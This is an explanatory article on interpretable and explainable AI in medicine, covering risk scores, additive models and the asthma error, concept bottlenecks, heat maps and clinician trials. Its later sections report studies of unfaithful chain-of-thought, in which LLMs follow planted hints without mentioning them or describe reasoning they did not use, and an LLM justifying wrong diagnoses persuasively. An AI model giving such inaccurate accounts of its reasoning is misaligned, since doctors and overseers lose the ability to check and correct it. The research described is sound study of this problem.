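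A points-based risk score awards whole-number points for a handful of facts about the patient, and the total corresponds to a level of risk. Physicians have developed hundreds of these by hand, including the National Early Warning Score. Software can now choose the points from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a program called RiskSLIM, which searches for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

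prediction error + *λ* × (number of inputs that carry points)

The designers choose *λ*. A larger value makes the program drop inputs that improve predictions only slightly, which keeps the score short enough to read.

A nurse using the National Early Warning Score can see where each point came from and discount any that are misleading, such as the oxygen points of a patient with chronic lung disease. The 2017 revision includes this correction by using a separate oxygen scale for some of these patients. But the points are crude, since a temperature of 39.0°C adds one point and 39.1°C adds two, even though patients with these temperatures hardly differ.

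### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

log-odds of disease = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% probability, and −2.2 means about 10%. The constant *β*₀ is the starting point for every patient. Each *f* is a curve the program learns from past cases, and its height at the patient's value is the amount to add.

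The same method can predict death instead of disease. One example is an 86-year-old with pneumonia, a temperature of 41.6°C and a history of asthma. The asthma figure below is invented, and the others approximate those of a real model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

| Term | Added to log-odds | Running total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
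| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Temperature 41.6°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Asthma | −0.30 | −1.15 | 24% |

The doctor can look at the whole curve for any row as well as this patient's value. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. In the pneumonia model, for instance, the term for age and cancer shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. Separate curves for the two inputs could not show this.

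A doctor reading the table would probably stop at the last row, because asthma should not make pneumonia safer.

### The asthma error

The real model contained this error, which dates back to a large project in the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model that uses straight lines instead of curves. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

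The project also tested a program that learned readable if-then rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than the others in the data, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would have denied them the care that was keeping such patients alive.

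The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma was protective. They knew how to fix this, for example by retraining the networks without asthma as an input, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so have looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could find that weight in the model and change it.

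Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project, using 46 inputs, and tested it on another 4,352. The model learned the asthma pattern again. Doctors can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or changing its value. In the example above, deleting the term raises the patient's predicted risk from 24% to 30%, and changing it to +0.30 raises the predicted risk to 37%.

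The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk, reports the same pattern for heart disease. The 1990s rules had not covered chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns.

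This case is awkward for the view that a good record of accuracy is enough. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the error improves the model's score on test data, because the asthma patients in that data had also received intensive care. Caruana adds that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what happens under usual care. A defender of opaque AI could correctly reply that a randomised trial of the model's admission decisions would have exposed the error, but some patients might have died in the trial.

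An engineer can also inspect a neural network this way to some extent, by switching a patient's asthma from "yes" to "no" and seeing how the prediction changes. But someone has to think of testing asthma, whereas the additive model displays a curve for every variable, including asthma. The doctor then has to judge which surprising curves are wrong, and a mistaken correction would make the model worse. Caruana and colleagues could not say whether a jump in risk at age 86 reflected how doctors treated very old patients or was an accident of the data.

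### Prototype models

A curve for each input tells a doctor nothing about an image, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Prototype models compare parts of the image with stored examples instead. During training, the network selects patches from past images as typical of each category. Given a new image, it finds the patch that most resembles each stored one and measures the similarity. The score for a category is then

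*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ

where each *s* is a similarity and each *w* is the weight of that stored patch.

Rudin's example is a model that identifies a sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to those of known sparrows. A similar model might show a dermatologist the edge of a mole next to the edge of a confirmed melanoma. If the match turned out to depend on a hair across the skin, the dermatologist could discount it and see how much of the score remained. But nobody can easily follow how the network calculates similarity, so the dermatologist may not know whether it matched the two edges by shape, colour or lighting.

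### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps:

findings = *g*(image)

diagnosis = *f*(findings)

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network estimates the probability of each finding on a fixed list, and a second model derives the diagnosis from those estimates. Koh and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), used this design to grade arthritis on knee X-rays that radiologists had already labelled with findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second step can take several forms. One model in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses a decision tree.

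Suppose a simple model adds weighted findings to get the log-odds of severe knee arthritis, and it marks the joint space as narrowed. The radiologist notices that the knee was at an angle, which made the space look narrower than it is, and changes that finding to 0.

| Finding | Model's estimate | Weight | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.9 | 3 | +2.7 | 0 |
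| Bone spurs | 0.2 | 2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Cysts | 0.1 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| **Log-odds** | | | +0.2 | −2.5 |
| **Probability of severe arthritis** | | | 55% | 8% |

When a radiologist corrects one finding, the model updates the diagnosis. MYCIN's users could likewise discount a result from a contaminated sample. The network that estimates the findings remains opaque, but a radiologist can check its estimates against the X-ray.

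Koh and colleagues found that such corrections significantly improved accuracy. The corrections may help less when a hospital's images differ from those the model learned from. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), corrections on unfamiliar medical images often need specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve results.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

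Rudin argues that models people can follow are not generally less accurate than models they cannot, although many researchers assume they are. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. People can also use what they learn from reading a model to make it more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms, while reading the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

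Rudin also gives a technical reason to expect that good interpretable models exist. When data are limited, many different models often perform almost equally well. The larger and more varied this group, the more likely it is to include a model that people can understand. This doesn't guarantee one for any particular disease, and finding one can take a great deal of computing and medical expertise.

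On this basis, Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well for tables of patient data. In the pneumonia study, the additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above two opaque tree-based methods (0.846 and 0.849). Recent studies usually compare logistic regression with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees into a model too complex to follow. In *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness* (2026), XGBoost's AUC of 0.938 was not significantly better than logistic regression's 0.931, and the researchers chose logistic regression because it was easier to interpret. XGBoost did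 have a significant lead of 0.018 in *Optimizing cardiovascular disease diagnosis through machine learning models integrating oxidized low-density lipoprotein* (2026), which means it would correctly rank about two more of every 100 pairs of one sick and one healthy person.

The two methods may appear to perform equally well only because a study was small. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) reports a gap of 0.004 between them, but with 78 patients the study had little chance of detecting a gap much below 0.031.

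Simple hand-made scores can be less accurate than logistic regression, which clinicians can also follow. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (2026) compared both with XGBoost, a more complex model, in emergency patients. XGBoost's AUC was 0.052 higher than that of the revised National Early Warning Score but only 0.015 higher than logistic regression's, and the difference from logistic regression was not significant. A hospital that finds its score too inaccurate may therefore be able to improve accuracy considerably by switching to logistic regression.

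Additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

The case for opaque networks is stronger for images, because these networks learn which patterns of pixels matter. Rudin accepts that they brought major gains but reports that prototype models have come close to matching them. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) tests this on several kinds of medical image. The paper's own system, also called DDxBasis, learns 144 visual concepts without labels and groups them into four to six scales, each contrasting two sets of diagnoses. The scales' contributions add up exactly to the model's decision. The table compares the system with ProtoViT, a prototype model, and with the best published results.

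| Images | ProtoViT | DDxBasis | Best published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 76.6 | 86.1 | 85.3–87.5 |
| Blood cells | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.9–99.0 |
| Bone marrow cells | 76.2 | 80.6 | 71.4–75.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 78.0 | 81.3 | 82.3–84.4 |

The chest X-ray figures are AUCs multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracy averaged across categories. The published models had different set-ups, including sharper images in some cases, so small gaps mean little. The results suggest that interpretable image models now lose little performance on some tasks but still lose some on chest X-rays. They also depend on a generous meaning of "interpretable", because a doctor can follow how DDxBasis adds up its evidence but not how its network turned pixels into concepts.

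An LLM can read a doctor's notes as written, while an additive model needs separate entries, such as "asthma: yes". Typing in findings was part of what made INTERNIST-1 so slow. An LLM could extract the entries from the notes and pass them to a readable model, much like a concept bottleneck for text. The doctor could then check each entry against the notes, but any information that did not fit an entry would be lost. Rudin's ban would therefore affect risk scores built from patient records much more than systems that discuss a whole case.

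### A test with kidney doctors and obstetricians

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) examines whether clinicians use the reasoning a model shows them, which accuracy figures do not measure. It studies AICare, a system that several Chinese hospital departments use. AICare predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman pregnant with more than one baby will give birth early. It plots the patient's risk over successive visits, ranks the test results that influenced the risk most, and lets the clinician click on a result to see how it has changed. An LLM adds a written summary.

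AICare's predictions come from a neural network, and its ranking comes from weights inside that network. A clinician can explore the output in detail but cannot follow the whole calculation, so AICare is not an interpretable model in the strict sense.

Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, each assessed five patients with AICare and five from an ordinary display of the same records. With AICare, they reported less mental effort (41.6 against 47.5 on a 100-point scale) and more confidence (3.7 against 3.3 out of 5). Both differences were statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy only for the eight participants at one hospital:

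| | With AICare | Without AICare |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Five senior clinicians | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| Three junior clinicians | 60.0% | 73.3% |

None of these differences was significant, and chance could easily explain them in groups this small. The figures for juniors are especially doubtful, because the study defines juniors as having five years' experience or less, and its participant list shows only one at that hospital. The rise in confidence is therefore better established than any rise in accuracy, which is worrying in a tool meant to help clinicians notice errors.

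In screen recordings of 12 participants, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors did, and moved between past and current results about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues warn that juniors may accept outputs passively even when the evidence is one click away. They infer this from how three juniors used the screen. The study did not measure how often juniors accepted wrong predictions, and a junior could have checked a result by reading it without moving the mouse.

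In interviews, some clinicians described the checking the designers had hoped for. One kidney specialist said that AICare's emphasis on sodium and a hormone she did not usually focus on had "opened up my thinking". Another noticed that the written summary flagged digestive disease when the patient's record showed none, and said that doctors could not trust a conclusion that contradicted common sense. The display helped her catch the error, but she also had to know what to look for.

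### Where interpretability breaks down

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many to check one by one as they had for pneumonia. Instead, they showed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. Such a list can help a doctor understand a prediction, but an error like the asthma one could be in a term the list leaves out. DDxBasis has the same problem, because a typical decision draws on 15 to 27 visual concepts. Huang and colleagues therefore grouped the concepts into scales, and one to three scales usually provide most of the evidence.

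Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that additive models with very few inputs can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups of patients. They also found that equally accurate additive models can contradict one another. The abundance of good models gives Rudin hope of finding a readable one, but it also makes the readable one harder to learn from. Its curves show exactly how it works, yet a clinician might draw a different conclusion about the disease from another model that predicts just as well.

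A number labelled "bone spurs" in a concept bottleneck model may not measure bone spurs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) examined which parts of an image influenced such numbers and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

Names that software adds after training can mislead too. One of DDxBasis's chest X-ray scales mainly tracked whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the back or the front. Staff often take front-to-back images at the bedside of patients too ill to stand, so the direction helps predict disease without being a sign of it. When the researchers looked only at back-to-front images, the naming software labelled this scale "hyperinflation", meaning overfilled lungs. A doctor who saw only that label would have taken it for a medical finding. Still, the scale gave the researchers something specific to investigate.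 In a separate test, they added a green dot to most melanoma images and a few others, and the model learned to rely on it. They then moved the dot to images of other kinds of lesion. Removing the scale that carried most of the dot's influence raised accuracy on those images from 58% to 78%.

**Leakage.** The estimates in a concept bottleneck can carry information that has nothing to do with their names. Suppose two knees both have bone spurs, but the model scores one at 0.81 and the other at 0.97. The second step may have learned that scores near 0.97 go with severe arthritis for some unrelated reason, such as the patient's age showing in the bone. In Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, leakage of this kind occurs when

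*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

Here *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another, *Ĉ* is the model's number for a finding, *C* is whether the finding is present, and *Y* is the diagnosis. The model's number gives more information about the diagnosis than the finding itself could.

In that case, a radiologist who reads "bone spurs: 0.97" has an incomplete account of the result. Correcting the number can also make the diagnosis worse, because setting it to 1 for both knees makes the finding right but removes the hidden information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for this leakage, in which researchers try to predict the diagnosis from the findings that should have least to do with it. A surprisingly good prediction is a sign of leakage.

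Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, though most researchers in the field want to eliminate it. A list of findings rarely includes everything that matters, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will miss diagnoses. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to use the extra information while still responding correctly when someone corrects a finding. This is a reasonable way to keep models accurate and correctable, but it does not give the doctor a complete explanation.

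Huang and colleagues tested a concept model with a separate channel for information outside its named findings. The model came within 1.1 points of DDxBasis on chest X-rays, but this channel carried between 35% and 79% of the evidence for its decisions, so a doctor could correct every named finding and still leave much of the model's reasoning unchanged.

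## Explanations added to opaque models

A hospital that wants the accuracy of an opaque model can still give its clinicians reasons for the model's output. Developers can add a post-hoc explanation, such as a coloured image or a paragraph of text, which software generates after the model has produced its output. Unlike the curves of an interpretable model, this explanation does not let anyone follow the calculation. It may help a clinician catch a mistake, but it may also make the mistake more convincing.

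### How software makes the explanations

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested four common aids to diagnosing skin disease: a confidence score, a heat map, a set of similar images and a written rationale.

To produce a confidence figure, the network first gives each possible diagnosis a raw score. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the only two options are melanoma, which scores 2.0, and a harmless mole, which scores 0.6, the probability of melanoma is 1/(1 + *e*^−1.4), or about 80%. The figure shows how strongly the network favours melanoma over the alternatives, but not why. It also covers only the diseases the developers included. One of the models in the experiment chose among 34 skin conditions, so it could give a confident answer for a patient whose condition was not on the list.

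A heat map colours the parts of an image that affected the result most. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works with the patterns that a network has learned to detect. For each pattern, it calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger, and uses the result as a weight. The heat at each position is then

max(0, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ)

where each *a* is the strength of a pattern at that position and each *w* is its weight. Suppose that at the edge of a mole one pattern has strength 0.9 and weight 0.6, and another has strength 0.2 and weight −0.4. The heat there is 0.54 − 0.08 = 0.46. The patterns have no names, and the map shows only the total. A dermatologist can see that the edge mattered, but not whether the network responded to its shape, its colour or a pen line that a nurse drew around it. According to *Explainability and Trust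 in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, post-hoc explanations can also be unstable, inconsistent and only loosely related to the model's logic.

A method called SHAP does a similar job for models that use patient records. It estimates how much each entry contributed to a prediction by averaging how the prediction changes when that entry is added to different combinations of the others. The review *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake such a contribution for a cause. For example, SHAP may correctly show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, even though asthma does not itself lower that risk.

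To find similar images, the network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and software looks for stored pictures with the most similar lists. Xu, Hu and colleagues showed three images each time, two from patients with a similar skin tone and one from a patient with a different skin tone. All three had the diagnosis the AI had predicted. Someone looking at a harmless mole that the AI labelled melanoma would therefore see three melanomas, and no harmless moles that might have looked just as similar.

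The written rationales came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The researchers gave it the picture and their own network's diagnosis, and it wrote reasons for that diagnosis. It had no access to the network's calculation, so it could argue for the diagnosis but not report how the network had reached it. In one case the network mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetrical too. GPT-4V rarely invented signs, and more often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present.

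When a doctor consults a chatbot, the same LLM usually produces both the diagnosis and the reasons. Many LLMs write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each new word depends on the text before it, so these steps can influence the answer, while a rationale written afterwards cannot.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. A rationale can be good medicine without being faithful, if it gives sound reasons that played no part in the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

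1. Each step matters, so that changing it can change the answer.
2. The answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else.
3. The text includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
4. The steps meet the relevant standards of good reasoning, such as logic.

The fourth condition is the least secure, as Barez and colleagues partly acknowledge, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning.

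One way to test the second and third conditions is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a hint that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
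|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% of cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

In a clinic, the hint might be a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis. If an LLM adopts that diagnosis and gives only medical reasons for it, the doctor may think the LLM reached it independently of the letter. The experiment probably exaggerates this danger, since few letters suggest a diagnosis as strongly as a statement that option B is correct.

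Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any short text has to leave out most of a network's calculation. On general reasoning questions, they found that many of the supposedly unfaithful explanations passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half for some models. When models could write more, their explanations mentioned the hint far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a good reason not to treat every omission as unfaithful. But whatever the reason for the omission, a doctor who doesn't know that the diagnosis came from the letter is missing the fact they most need.

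Another test removes or changes the evidence. Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to quote the part of the question behind each step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Overlapping signs weaken this as evidence of unfaithfulness, because a patient with five signs of a disease still has four after one is deleted. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points after the deletions. Afolabi and colleagues say that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and the models had few wrong answers to begin with.

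In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit of 14 LLMs on medical multiple-choice questions. They changed a clinically important detail, such as a patient's age or the severity of a symptom, and checked both the reasoning and the answer. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 still discussed the acute form and gave the same answer.

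In the 11 models whose reasoning could be examined, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same 72.9% of the time. The problem is the omission from the reasoning, which seldom mentioned the detail. The unchanged answers were mostly reasonable, since two clinicians found that almost all the edits they checked left the original answer defensible. Two further tests did not depend on what the reasoning mentioned. Damaging the reasoning barely changed accuracy in most of the models, and nine models that also answered without writing any reasoning were typically about as accurate without it.

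These models could still see the full question after the researchers damaged their reasoning, so they may have solved it again. Most were small, and none of the 11 got more than 68% of the unedited questions right. The audit includes GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers had not stored those models' reasoning for the edited questions. The 72.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which may depend more on their written steps for harder cases.

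Some unfaithful reasoning can be detected only by examining a model's internal computations. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. The explanation was coherent, so nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading it. A hospital that buys access to a commercial LLM usually cannot examine the model's internal computations.

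Xu, Gao and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and point out that such text may still help a reader check the answer. A doctor can use a rationale as an argument about the patient without believing that it describes how the model reached its answer. If the rationale cites a test, the doctor can look for it in the record, as the physicians in Qazi's trial could have done with the non-existent electromyogram. But the doctor cannot safely conclude that the AI ignored a misleading letter just because the rationale doesn't mention it, or that the diagnosis is wrong just because one of the reasons is.

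Researchers often treat a model's reasoning text as a record of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had an LLM classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 14 of the 35 on medical AI, central claims depended on the reasoning text reflecting the model's real computation.

### Justifying a diagnosis or finding a fault

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that the explanation methods of the time were unlikely to give clinicians what they needed for decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorously testing the AI instead, where it was developed and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use. The objection is strongest for a single case, because a method might describe a model well on most patients but badly on this one, and the doctor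 cannot tell when that has happened. Even a perfectly faithful heat map would only show where the network found its evidence, and the diagnosis could still be wrong.

Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes their term "ersatz understanding" for what users get from such explanations. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Ghassemi, turn the criticism into a dilemma in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. If a simpler second model matched the opaque one completely, nobody would need the opaque one. If it doesn't match, or nobody knows whether it does, its explanations are unreliable. The dilemma counts against claims to explain a model completely, but a partial explanation can still be correct, as when a heat map shows that a pneumonia prediction depended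 on the ribs.

The usual reply is that explanations help developers find faults, which Afroogh and colleagues accept. Developers are better placed to do this than doctors because they can look for patterns across thousands of explanations. In Jabbour's experiment, few clinicians could have worked out from one or two heat maps that a model was using bone density as a sign of age. A developer who saw bone highlighted in the maps for hundreds of pneumonia predictions would have good reason to investigate, even if some of the maps were wrong.

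This use of explanations can also reveal errors that the testing Ghassemi and colleagues recommend can miss. The asthma error would have improved a model's score on a test against past records, and researchers found it by looking at what a model had learned. Explanations can therefore improve the diagnosis a doctor receives even if they give the doctor no good reason to believe it.

### How lay people and physicians used explanations of skin diagnoses

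The skin experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues, published in final form in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested how people use explanations, whether or not the explanations are faithful. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see AI predictions in one of four formats: with only a confidence figure, with a heat map, with similar images, or with an LLM rationale. They also varied whether people saw the AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis.

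In the first part, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 moles were melanoma or harmless. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Participants' average accuracy was 69.7% without the AI and 75.8% with it.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
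| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With LLM rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The LLM rationale had the largest effect in both directions, which suggests that it made people follow the AI more without helping them judge when to do so. People found even poor rationales persuasive. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT article on the study, reports the researchers' finding that lay people were more convinced when the explanations were vague or generic.

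Following the AI still helped on average, because it was usually right. At the rates in the table, the LLM rationale produces better results than the bare prediction whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. For a member of the public with a very accurate AI and no doctor nearby, a persuasive explanation could do more good than harm. The harm falls on people whose melanoma the AI has missed, because the rationale makes them less likely to seek help.

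In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the most likely diseases from photographs without a list of options. They put the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases without AI, and accuracy rose by 21.5 points with it. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the improvement as 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 points with the LLM rationale. This difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the rationale helped or did harm.

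Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, and Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the physicians got only about one case in nine right by themselves and so had few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong diagnosis from the AI would have deferred completely, with no effect on accuracy.

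The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of them than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they got cases right only when the AI did. This supports the idea that experience helps, but the measure has a similar flaw. Someone who ignored the AI and made their own mistakes on the cases it got wrong would also count as deferential. Among physicians, the "deferential" share rose by 19 points when an LLM rationale came before their own diagnosis rather than after it.

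The rationale did benefit physicians in one way, because their confidence matched their accuracy better with it than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient, a benefit that the accuracy figures do not measure.

### When reasoning helped radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) found a clearer advantage for explanations. In the trial, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

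Compared with no AI, accuracy was 12.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning, 5.0 points higher with the brief answer and 2.5 points higher with the list. Of these gains, only the one with step-by-step reasoning was significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with reasoning than with the brief answer, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in the liver. She had melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4 left melanoma out of its list of five possible diagnoses but named it when answering step by step, on the grounds that the long-standing blindness suggested a disease that had started in the eye. A radiologist could check that reason against the case description.

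Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust GPT-4. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, depending on whether its diagnosis and its explanation were correct.

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
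| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists resisted wrong diagnoses far better with reasoning than with the list, but no better than with the brief answer. They accepted more correct diagnoses with reasoning than with the brief answer, specifically those with faulty explanations. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, the faulty steps should have made them more doubtful, although these may have been easier cases.

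Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the group shown its reasoning also received more correct diagnoses. Reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for such differences. But it had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong. That analysis leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, so neither analysis settles whether the reasoning itself helped.

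### Why the two experiments differ

The results conflict less than they appear to, because their confidence intervals overlap and a benefit of one to four points from written reasons would fit both. The physicians' part of the skin experiment had only about 40 participants per format, and the radiology trial had 23 to 30 per group.

Whether the reasons come from the same model that made the diagnosis probably matters most. GPT-4V was prompted to justify another model's diagnosis, whether or not it was correct, and the researchers say their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 produced the reasons and the diagnosis together, so asking for reasons could improve the diagnosis. A hospital that adds an LLM to explain an existing image classifier's diagnoses should not expect the trial's benefits, because the LLM does not make the diagnosis.

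The tasks also differed in how easily users could check the explanations. The radiologists could compare a claim about years of blindness with the written history. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, and a phrase such as "irregular border" is hard to check if the border is ambiguous and skin disease is not one's specialty. The radiologists were working in their own field, where they could often recognise a reason that did not fit. Such expertise may also be why the specialists in the South Korean study resisted wrong diagnoses.

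The two trials also compared reasoning with somewhat different baselines. In the skin experiment, the bare prediction came with a confidence figure, while the radiologists' brief answer had no numerical probability but often included a short reason.

Studies of explanations that resemble a dermatologist's reasoning are more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the AI marked the relevant part of a lesion and described what it found there. Dermatologists trusted it more than an AI without explanations and were more confident in their diagnoses. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, but a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports a gain in diagnostic accuracy.

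### Whether visible reasoning makes an AI seem superior

An LLM's reasoning may affect how much authority people give it, apart from anything the reasoning contains. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, set out how this might happen, with medicine as their main example:

1. Text such as "I initially assumed this, but on reflection" resembles a person thinking, so users describe the AI as a thinker.
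2. This makes it seem like something that could take over a judgment.
3. Claims that AI outperforms doctors make it seem better at judging than the user.
4. The user then defers, possibly on questions far beyond the tasks on which anyone has tested the AI.

Lack and colleagues do not claim that visible reasoning is enough to cause deference. People regard one another as thinkers without trusting everyone to calculate a drug dose, so the belief that the AI knows better has to come from the third step. The paper also points out that many products show only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". A doctor who reads the summary may be two steps removed from the AI's calculation.

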